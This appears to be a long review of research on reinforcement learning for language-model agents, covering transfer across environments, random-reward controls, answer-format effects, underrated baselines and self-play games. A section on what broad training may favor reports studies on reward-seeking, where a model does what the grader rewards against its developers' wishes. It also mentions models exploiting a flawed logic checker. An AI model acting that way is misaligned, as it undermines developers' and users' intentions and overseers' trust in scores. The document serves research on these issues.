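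The order of training also made a large difference in unseen environments. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores of 40.6 on TextCraft and 24.1 on ALFWorld, compared with 25.0 and 14.1 for the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to moving from an easy environment, with helpful feedback, to a hard one. But the reverse order scored almost 11 points higher on WebShop, which their explanation doesn't predict. Each order had only one training run, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

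Xi and colleagues then trained agents in all five environments, either in sequence or on a random mixture. The two methods gave similar final scores, and the order hardly mattered in the sequences they tried, so developers can add an environment later without retraining the model on everything at once. Over a long sequence, forgetting was greater in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the other environments. The experiment can't show whether training in five environments transfers better than training in one, because no unseen environment was left to test. Training in four and testing in the fifth would answer that question.

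### Office tasks and software benchmarks

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, ran a much broader experiment, described in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The company trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters that uses only about 10 billion for each token, on 363 tasks modeled on professional work. The tasks fall into 27 categories, none of them software engineering, and involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems, web browsers and command lines. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 turns and often combines several tools.

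Before training, Qwen rarely solved these tasks, so RL alone would have had little to reinforce. Mehta and colleagues first had a stronger open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the training tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen on 3,000 of Kimi's best attempts. They then applied RL to the same tasks using GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole attempt instead of each token.

A program scores each attempt by the share of criteria it meets, such as 8 of 10. An attempt that meets at least half of them earns that share as its reward. Below half, the reward can't fall beneath an "effort floor":

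e = 0.05 × min(tool calls, 6) + 0.05 if the attempt ends normally + 0.05 if it uses a variety of tools

The reward floor can reach 0.40, so an agent that makes six varied tool calls, finishes normally and meets one of ten criteria earns 0.40 instead of 0.10. An agent that does the same but meets four criteria also earns 0.40. For low-scoring attempts, the reward therefore encourages the agent to try and to finish, but often doesn't distinguish more progress from less.

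This design was used because full successes were rare. With four attempts per task, the model fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks at least once, but it earned a reward above zero at least once on 82.7%. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for parts of an attempt, and the model learned to optimize those parts instead of completing the task.

Mehta and colleagues then compared the trained model with the original on 40 similar held-out tasks and five outside benchmarks.

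| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back tasks | the same kinds of office work | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench | customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | tool calling | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing issues in real code repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | difficult command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

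The SWE-Bench Pro result is the best evidence of transfer here, because the training included no such tasks. The gain of 5.8 points amounts to about 42 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, more than chance would usually produce. The Terminal-Bench 2 result is far less informative, because the gain amounts to two or three of about 90 tasks.

The larger gain on Toolathlon may partly reflect familiarity with its tools. The training tasks were inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its tools and their interfaces, though none of its tasks. Its leaderboard also influenced the choice of base model and teacher. In an earlier set of results, the model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0 to 16.5%, possibly in part because the model became more likely to start and finish them. This explanation fits the rise on finance tasks, from 25.0% to 35.1%, less well.

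### Habits that carried over

Mehta and colleagues also looked for changes in how the agent worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It looked things up about as often as before, but the share of retrieved text it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its code changes added fewer lines, 112 on average instead of 416, though a few attempts with very large files could account for much of the drop.

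These figures cover all 731 tasks, so they aren't cherry-picked. The agent ran tests in nearly twice as many attempts, but its success rate rose by only 5.8 points.

The individual examples suggest that the trained model has similar habits in office work and code. In an office task to produce a library catalogue, the original model wrote a file with 44 books, read it back and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. In a coding task, the original model broke a new requirement to satisfy an outdated test, whereas the trained model identified that the test no longer applied.

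Mehta and colleagues focused on pairs where the original model failed and the trained model succeeded. Such pairs will nearly always make the trained model look more careful. It would also help to check the tasks that only the original model solved, since the trained model might be careless on those.

It is also unclear whether RL produced these habits. The reward included no term for running tests, but the agent could have learned to check its work from the 3,000 Kimi K2.6 attempts it imitated before RL. Testing the model between imitation and RL would separate the effects of the two stages, but the study reports only their combined result from a single training run. It also didn't include a run without the effort floor.

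One result suggests that more varied training helps. When Mehta and colleagues repeated RL on the same 363 tasks for a second and third pass, training reward declined and performance got worse. They suggest that new tasks would have helped more than further repetition. This is plausible, but new tasks of the same kinds might have worked just as well as new environments.

### Coding tasks without imitation

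A later Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), removes the uncertainty about imitation by training Kimi K2.7 Code with RL alone. This open-weight model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and is far larger than the models in most experiments on transfer. Training made about one pass over 1,000 requests for changes to real code repositories and 700 command-line tasks.

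Hidden checks grade each attempt, and on repository tasks another set of tests guards features that already worked:

reward = (1 if every existing feature still works, otherwise 0) × share of requested checks passed

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns a reward of 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns zero, so the agent can't gain reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

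Partial credit matters most on hard tasks, where groups without a full success are common. If an agent fully solves a task on 10% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Such groups can still be useful for training, as with ProCredit.

The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the gain in percentage points.

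| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

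The combined evidence for a gain is strong, although three of the intervals include zero. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so Mehta and colleagues count the two as one task set. Across the five sets, the average gain was 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. Three of the sets were released after the company had collected its training tasks, so those training tasks can't have been written to resemble them. The gain across these three sets was also statistically significant (p = 0.004).

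The baseline scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are less certain because they come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model on DeepSWE themselves, it solved only 30 tasks, so using the public score makes their gain look smaller. They did not do the same check for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used a scaffold (the program that runs the agent) unlike the one in training. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has no baseline from the company's own tests, and the agent's score on SWE-Marathon rose by four tasks out of 20. This weakens the claim that the gains carry over to other scaffolds.

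### Why a small change could have large effects

The original model often came close to success. In its 83 failed DeepSWE attempts, it passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested feature. One task listed 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The original model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them on the specified object and passed all 137.

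Training could therefore turn many failures into successes by making the agent slightly more thorough, without teaching it much about programming. Being more thorough would help on many kinds of software tasks.

In some examples, the trained model did more than attend to detail. One SWE-Marathon task required the agent to write a decompression program without a reference program to check its results against. The trained model first wrote a compressor, used it to make test files, and checked that the decompressor recovered the originals. The training set contained no compression tasks. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work rather than gaining new domain knowledge.

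The trained model also took fewer steps per attempt. The median fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so the gains on these benchmarks didn't come from taking more steps.

These examples again come from tasks that only the trained model solved, and the study includes only one training run. Its benchmarks mostly cover software and command-line work, although Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks in science, hardware and media. The results are therefore good evidence that RL on varied coding tasks improves performance on other coding tasks, but they provide little evidence about its effect on household chores, shopping or customer service.

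### Was it the variety?

Surge AI's results look much better than those of Xi and colleagues, but the variety of environments is only one possible reason. The company's models are 17 to 140 times larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its tasks also take longer, and it rewards models for meeting individual requirements. A large model may already be able to check its work, so training may only have to make it do so more often, whereas a small model's training may go toward learning each environment's commands.

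Researchers could separate these explanations by training several copies of one model on the same number of tasks for the same number of steps. One copy would get all its tasks from a single environment, another from five, and another from 25. They would then test every copy in environments that none had seen. If the number of tasks grew with the number of environments, any improvement could come from extra practice rather than variety. The choice of environments also matters, since Xi and colleagues' BabyAI results show that adding the wrong one can hurt performance.

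Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the kind of expert-written tasks that its studies find effective. Both papers disclose important weaknesses, and the coding study reports confidence intervals for every benchmark. Still, independent researchers should repeat the experiments before developers treat gains of this size as typical.

### What else broad training may favor

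A habit that helps in every training environment may still be one that developers don't want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that, even if its developers or users want something else.

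A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), describes this kind of selection with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its standard form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w · Δz] / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows a trait, w measures how much training amplifies that attempt, and a bar denotes an average. The first term is selection, which spreads a trait if the attempts that show it tend to earn more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one version of the model to the next. Selection depends only on correlation, so a trait can spread without causing the reward.

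The paper tested the equation on features inside a model during 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics. It held the features' scores fixed, so that only selection could change how common they were. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but not with the size of the change. This supports the general account of selection, but the experiment used only one kind of task, so it doesn't test the effect of training on varied tasks.

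An example with invented numbers can show why variety might matter. Suppose training lasts 200 steps, and the odds that the model uses a habit grow by 5% at each step where the habit raises the reward. A local habit that raises the reward in only one environment starts at odds of 1 to 10, while a general habit that raises it in every environment starts at 1 to 1,000.

If all 200 steps are in the first environment, the local habit dominates by about step 100. The general habit's odds then stop rising, because attempts already succeed without it. If the steps are divided equally among ten environments, only 20 of them strengthen the local habit, raising its odds to about 1 to 4, while all 200 strengthen the general habit, raising its odds to about 17 to 1.

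*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a different toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed to make it dominant by roughly the same factor.

This argument applies equally to good habits. Reading instructions carefully and testing one's work also help in almost every environment, and at the start of training, a model probably does both far more often than it reasons about graders. Variety favors habits that help in most environments over ones that help in only a few, but which general habit prevails depends on how common each one is at the start and on how often seeking reward scores higher than doing the task well.

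There is some direct evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. Apollo Research concludes that RL can produce models that may act against their developers' intentions when they expect more reward for doing so.

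The experiment compares earlier and later stages of training, not narrow and varied training, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find it. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's RL differed from o3's, so the result doesn't refute the original one, but it does suggest that reward-seeking depends on the model or the details of its training.

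Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training could favor equally, and that none of them is certain to arise. Developers may also be able to make the intended motivation just as successful during training. One proposed technique is inoculation prompting, where the training instructions permit an unwanted shortcut so that a model can take it without learning to disobey.

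In Surge AI's coding tasks, the agent can't read the hidden tests, so its best strategy is to study the request and check every requirement. A model that wants to do the job well would do this, and so would one that only wants to satisfy the grader. They would behave differently only where the grader is wrong, for example when it checks for something the user didn't ask for or leaves out something they asked for. Benchmarks with accurate graders therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many environments they cover.

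## Measuring a gain against the untrained model

A higher score after RL can mean that the model reasons better. It can also mean that the model now puts its answers where the grader checks for them, that it recalls test problems from pretraining, or that researchers tested the untrained model badly. Most research on these alternatives uses single-turn mathematics, where experiments take little compute, but all three can affect agents too.

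### Learning the answer format

A grading program usually reads the final answer from a marked place in the model's output, so a right answer in the wrong place counts as a failure. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of RL's gain comes from correcting such misplaced answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and gave a reward only if the correct number appeared inside answer tags or a LaTeX box.

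They then scored every output in three ways. Strict accuracy uses the same rule as the reward. Lenient accuracy counts a correct answer in any format. The tag rate is the share of outputs that contain the tags or the box, whether or not the answer is right.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, in a second comparison | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
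| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

The shorter run more than tripled strict accuracy but raised lenient accuracy by only 3.3 points. The confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, so the lenient gain is four problems. In one example, both models correctly worked out that the answer was 7, using essentially the same arithmetic, but only the trained model included the tags.

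Longer training had a larger effect, raising strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate, so if only the tag rate had changed, strict accuracy would have reached 0.300 × 0.983 = 29.5%. Format therefore explains about two-thirds of the rise. The rest comes from more correct answers, which Du and colleagues call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They are probably right, but the lenient gain is only about 13 problems. Lenient scoring also falls back on the last number in the text, so it can still mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes another number after it.

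When a model learns the expected answer format, its higher score on another benchmark can look like transfer. One model trained on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K gained 13 points in strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 but only 3 in lenient accuracy.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the untrained model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its answers were correct on average. On these problems, RL made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already sometimes reach. This is weak evidence about harder problems, which an untrained model may almost never solve.

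The size of the format effect depends on the model and the prompt. In a pilot test for *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, so most of the measured gain came from stating an answer at all. The paper also describes a 32-billion-parameter base model that boxed nearly every answer when prompted to, which leaves little formatting for RL to fix.

For agents, action syntax plays the role of the answer box. Researchers can separate correct syntax from good choices by reporting the share of valid actions alongside the success rate, and by rerunning the test with a program that accepts any clearly intended command.

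### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but rewarded its attempts at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the model was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

Training with random rewards serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If random rewards produce almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards do, comparing the trained model with the untrained one can't show how much of the gain depends on the rewards being correct. Researchers proposed three main explanations for the effect of random rewards in 2025, and each leads to different predictions.

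| Explanation | If clipping is switched off | On new problems | On other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens common habits | The gain disappears | The gain remains if the habit helps | Models gain if their common habits are useful |
| The model memorized the test | The gain may remain | The gain disappears | Models gain if they have seen the test |
| Strong models tolerate bad rewards | The gain remains | The gain remains if the model is usually right | Any strong model can gain |

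*Spurious Rewards* itself proposes the clipping explanation. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out. Clipping upsets this balance because its limits (here 20% in either direction) affect some tokens more than others.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so the net push on the token's probability is upward. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, and gets almost no net push. Over many steps, the model becomes more likely to do what it already usually did.

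One such habit in Qwen was working through problems by writing Python code that was never run. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted toward whichever action the starting model was more likely to choose, while a plain policy gradient behaved as expected.

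Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the explanation by switching clipping off. (They are not the Chen teams behind the AppWorld and FrozenLake studies.) Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved with random rewards, and with clipping it sometimes got worse. They also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because large random updates can cancel out over time while a small, consistent correction adds up.

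Some of the evidence for memorization comes from a test in which Wu and colleagues showed models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

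If recall explains the gains, random rewards should fail on problems that no model has seen. Wu and colleagues therefore generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 for training and 300 for validation at each length. The answers are often long decimals, so they gave partial credit for being close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

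On long arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. This supports the memorization explanation, but long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways other than being new to the model, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 may not help on a 10-step calculation.

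In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that it was recalling answers. During training with incorrect rewards, the model became more confident of the correct MATH-500 answers even as it got worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. The researchers could raise or lower its performance on MATH-500, which is contaminated, by amplifying or suppressing certain neurons. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this gain came from learning the format.

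Chen and colleagues favor model strength. When most attempts are correct, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. If n of G attempts are correct, the credit that correct answers lose on average is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. However, the same formula gives the total credit that correct answers would receive from accurate rewards, so random rewards remove the entire signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why strong models train more steadily under random rewards, but not why they improve.

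Chen and colleagues did find gains outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. They conclude that contamination can't explain the results, but they also write that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Memorization therefore remains a possible explanation for the Llama model's gain.

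### The dispute in 2026

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that none of the three explanations fully accounts for. They studied OLMo-2-7B because there was little or no earlier evidence that it benefits from random rewards. They tested checkpoints from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with more task-specific data, on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

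At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. Shortly into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. The effect of random rewards varied widely across 12 mid-training checkpoints, with average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points and gains above 10 points at only three.

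Recall of specific test problems can't explain these gains, because the problems were new. To test the model-strength explanation, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on identical saved attempts with identical random rewards, so both learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded answers. The later checkpoint still gained more, with 13.7 points versus 2.9 on one set of attempts and 4.5 versus 0.6 on the other. The second comparison is weak because a single run that reached 80% accounts for almost all of the 4.5 points.

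Another experiment replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn to solve problems from meaningless questions, so this training must have made existing skills easier to use. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, and the mid-training data may have included similar problems.

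Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies published up to September 2026, still call the cause of gains from random rewards an open question. Several causes probably contribute. There is strong evidence of memorization for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, where most of the early claims originated, but random rewards can also bring out skills that a model has but seldom uses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, similarly trace conflicting RL results to how well a model already suits the task.

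Research in this area relies too heavily on one model family. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi counted that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. They recommend testing more than one family, adding controls with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and using benchmarks newer than the model. Contamination can also enter during RL if the training problems overlap with the test. *LaRA* (2026) proposes a way to detect this from the model's internal representations.

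### Underrated base models

A test that understates the base model's ability exaggerates the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers and compared their baseline scores with official figures and standardized evaluations. In most of the papers, the base model's reported score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when properly tested. The low baseline scores probably came from unsuitable prompts, answer parsers that missed correct answers, poor sampling temperatures, short output limits and a lack of worked examples.

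The random-reward study, one of the seven, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a re-evaluation of mathematical benchmarks, reported 64.3% for the same model. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 6, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to about 14.

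This calculation mixes two test setups. In the discussion of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader pointed out that a better setup might add 15 points to the trained model's score too. The researchers agreed that both models should be tested with the better setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

Other evidence supports their suspicion. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward study, reports a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's message, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score the model had reached without the template.

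A useful summary is the share of RL's gain that a method without training can recover. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) defines it as

R = (method − base) / (RL − base)

where each term is a pass@1 score. Du and colleagues' results show how much R can vary.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no worked examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
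| RL-trained model, no worked examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On GSM8K, R is 0.97, so a few examples in the prompt raised the score nearly as much as RL did. On MATH-500, R is only 0.36, and the trained model stayed 16 points ahead of the best baseline, so most of the gain remained.

The answer checker needs the same care. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A model trained against one of these checkers learns to write answers in the form that checker accepts, while the base model keeps losing points for correct answers in other forms.

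An agent's baseline has even more settings. The base agent needs clear instructions for the action format, an example of a successful attempt, a suitable temperature, and enough turns and context. Researchers should tune these on validation tasks with about as much effort as they spend on the training settings. They should then retest the trained agent with the improved setup.

### Why new tasks in the same environment are not enough

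Testing on held-out tasks reveals one kind of false gain, the memorization of individual training tasks. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the model's outputs on training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It had learned to give only the answer, presumably from memory, but it still wrote solutions of normal length on other problems.

However, as Mehta and colleagues point out, tasks from the same environment share its tools, templates and grader. An agent that exploits a flaw in the grader will therefore score well on those tasks too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule assigned to examples. Some RL-trained models simply listed the labels. The same checker would have accepted such answers on new problems too.

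Mehta and colleagues therefore use their held-out tasks, where their agent gained most, only to check that training worked. They test for transfer on benchmarks with different tasks and graders.

An outside benchmark stays independent only if its scores don't influence training. Suppose a team saves 20 equally good checkpoints and tests each on a benchmark with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Choosing the reward, the learning rate or the stopping point by the benchmark's results creates the same bias. Mehta and colleagues used no outside scores for any of these decisions. The safest approach is to choose the checkpoint using validation tasks from the training environment, then run each outside benchmark once.

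### A protocol for an agent study

Suppose a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop and wants to know whether the training made it a better agent and a better reasoner. The table gives invented success rates for six versions of the model.

| Version | New WebShop tasks | ALFWorld, not used in training | New mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, default prompt | 10 | 15 | 40 |
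| Base model, tuned prompt and settings | 25 | 24 | 46 |
| SFT on successful attempts at the training tasks | 45 | 25 | 46 |
| RL with random rewards | 27 | 24 | 47 |
| RL with rewards for valid actions only | 34 | 28 | 46 |
| RL with rewards for success | 65 | 30 | 48 |

Compared with the base model under its default prompt, RL appears to add 55 points on WebShop, 15 on ALFWorld and 8 in mathematics. Compared with the tuned base model, the gains are 40, 6 and 2 points, which poor prompting and parsing cannot explain.

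The SFT version trains on the base model's own successful attempts at the same tasks, so it brings in no knowledge from a stronger teacher. It tests whether copying successes is enough to produce the gain. It achieves half of the remaining WebShop gain, and the other 20 points are evidence for an effect specific to RL.

Random rewards test whether the training process itself brings out the model's existing habits. The rewards should come about as often as the base model succeeds, and the run should have the same length and settings as the real one. In this example, random rewards add almost nothing to the tuned baseline on WebShop, so this effect is not the main cause of the gain there. In mathematics, they bring the score within a point of real RL's, so the team has no good evidence of better mathematical reasoning.

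The version rewarded for valid actions tests whether the agent mainly learned the interface. It accounts for 9 of the 40 remaining points on WebShop but 4 of the 6 on ALFWorld, which suggests that most of the transfer to ALFWorld came from learning to write commands correctly.

Each trained version needs several seeds, because one lucky run can create or hide a gain of this size. If the standard deviation of scores across seeds is 2 points, the difference in mean score between two versions with five seeds each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Real RL's 2-point lead over the valid-action version on ALFWorld would then be inconclusive.

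The team should also measure pass@k for several values of k, to distinguish greater reliability on tasks the untrained model could already solve from success on new ones. They should repeat this with limits of perhaps 5, 10 and 20 turns to see whether the gain depends on having extra turns. Each model should run at the temperature that suits it best.

Testing the agent in unseen environments rules out the possibility that it learned only WebShop's pages and grader. Transfer varies so much between environments that the team should choose several before training starts. The mathematics problems should be newer than the base model, so that it can't have memorized them, and the team should report both strict and lenient scores to rule out gains from learning the answer format. The team can also check for contamination with little extra work by showing the model partial problems, as Wu and colleagues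 did.

Training four versions with five seeds each takes 20 runs, which is more compute than many teams have. The tuned baseline should come first, since it needs no training and removes much of the apparent gain in this example. For a claim about better reasoning, the random-reward control should come next, because it shows whether the gain depends on rewarding the model for the right things.

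## Effects on mathematics, science and other general reasoning

RL on simple games has raised a model's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks by 10 points, and RL on mathematics has raised scores on some reading and planning tests by more than that. Nearly all gains this large have been in models that had only been pretrained. When a model has already been tuned to follow instructions or to reason, its scores usually change by a few points, and sometimes they fall.

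### From games to mathematics and science

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three short two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a negotiation game about trading resources. (This Liu team is unconnected with the studies of transfer between environments.) One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. The reward, given at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

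The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a single baseline would credit the model just for moving first. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average reward b for each game G and each role p, and calculates

A = R − b(G, p)

Training subtracts each player's own average reward, or baseline, from the reward for a game. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win (+1) counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without these separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

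The table shows averages over eight benchmarks: six in mathematics, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The imitation column is for copies trained on games that the larger Qwen3-32B played and won.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Before | Imitation | Self-play RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | pretraining | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
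| Qwen3-8B-Base | pretraining | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base (Llama family) | pretraining | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | tuned for instructions | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | tuned for reasoning | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | tuned for instructions | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 | +1.0 |

(The last row is recalculated from the individual scores, because the printed averages for that model don't match them.)

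Three seeds of Qwen3-4B-Base gave 44.5 with a spread of about 0.5, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky run. The gain also appears outside the Qwen family. There is less evidence from tests published after a model's release. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came out in 2024, so its original training data can't include the 2025 AIME problems. Its score on them rose from 0.7% to 1.8%, about ten more correct answers in 960 attempts.

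Some of the gains can't come from new knowledge. Octothinker's MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.8 to 49.3 after training on three small games, which contain no biology or law. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, its score rose from 22.1, no better than guessing, to 33.8. Training probably got the model to finish its reasoning and give an answer. Records of the games are consistent with this. At the start of a training run, games averaged 1.7 moves, with about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per move. Nobody can win tic-tac-toe in fewer than five moves, so many games must have ended early, presumably on invalid moves. After 128 steps, games averaged 7.6 moves, with 1,600 tokens per move.

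A control experiment suggests that this isn't the whole story. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents.

| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Six mathematics benchmarks | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.4 | 30.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 26.3 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 29.4 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
| Itself | 42.0 | 37.0 | 57.7 |

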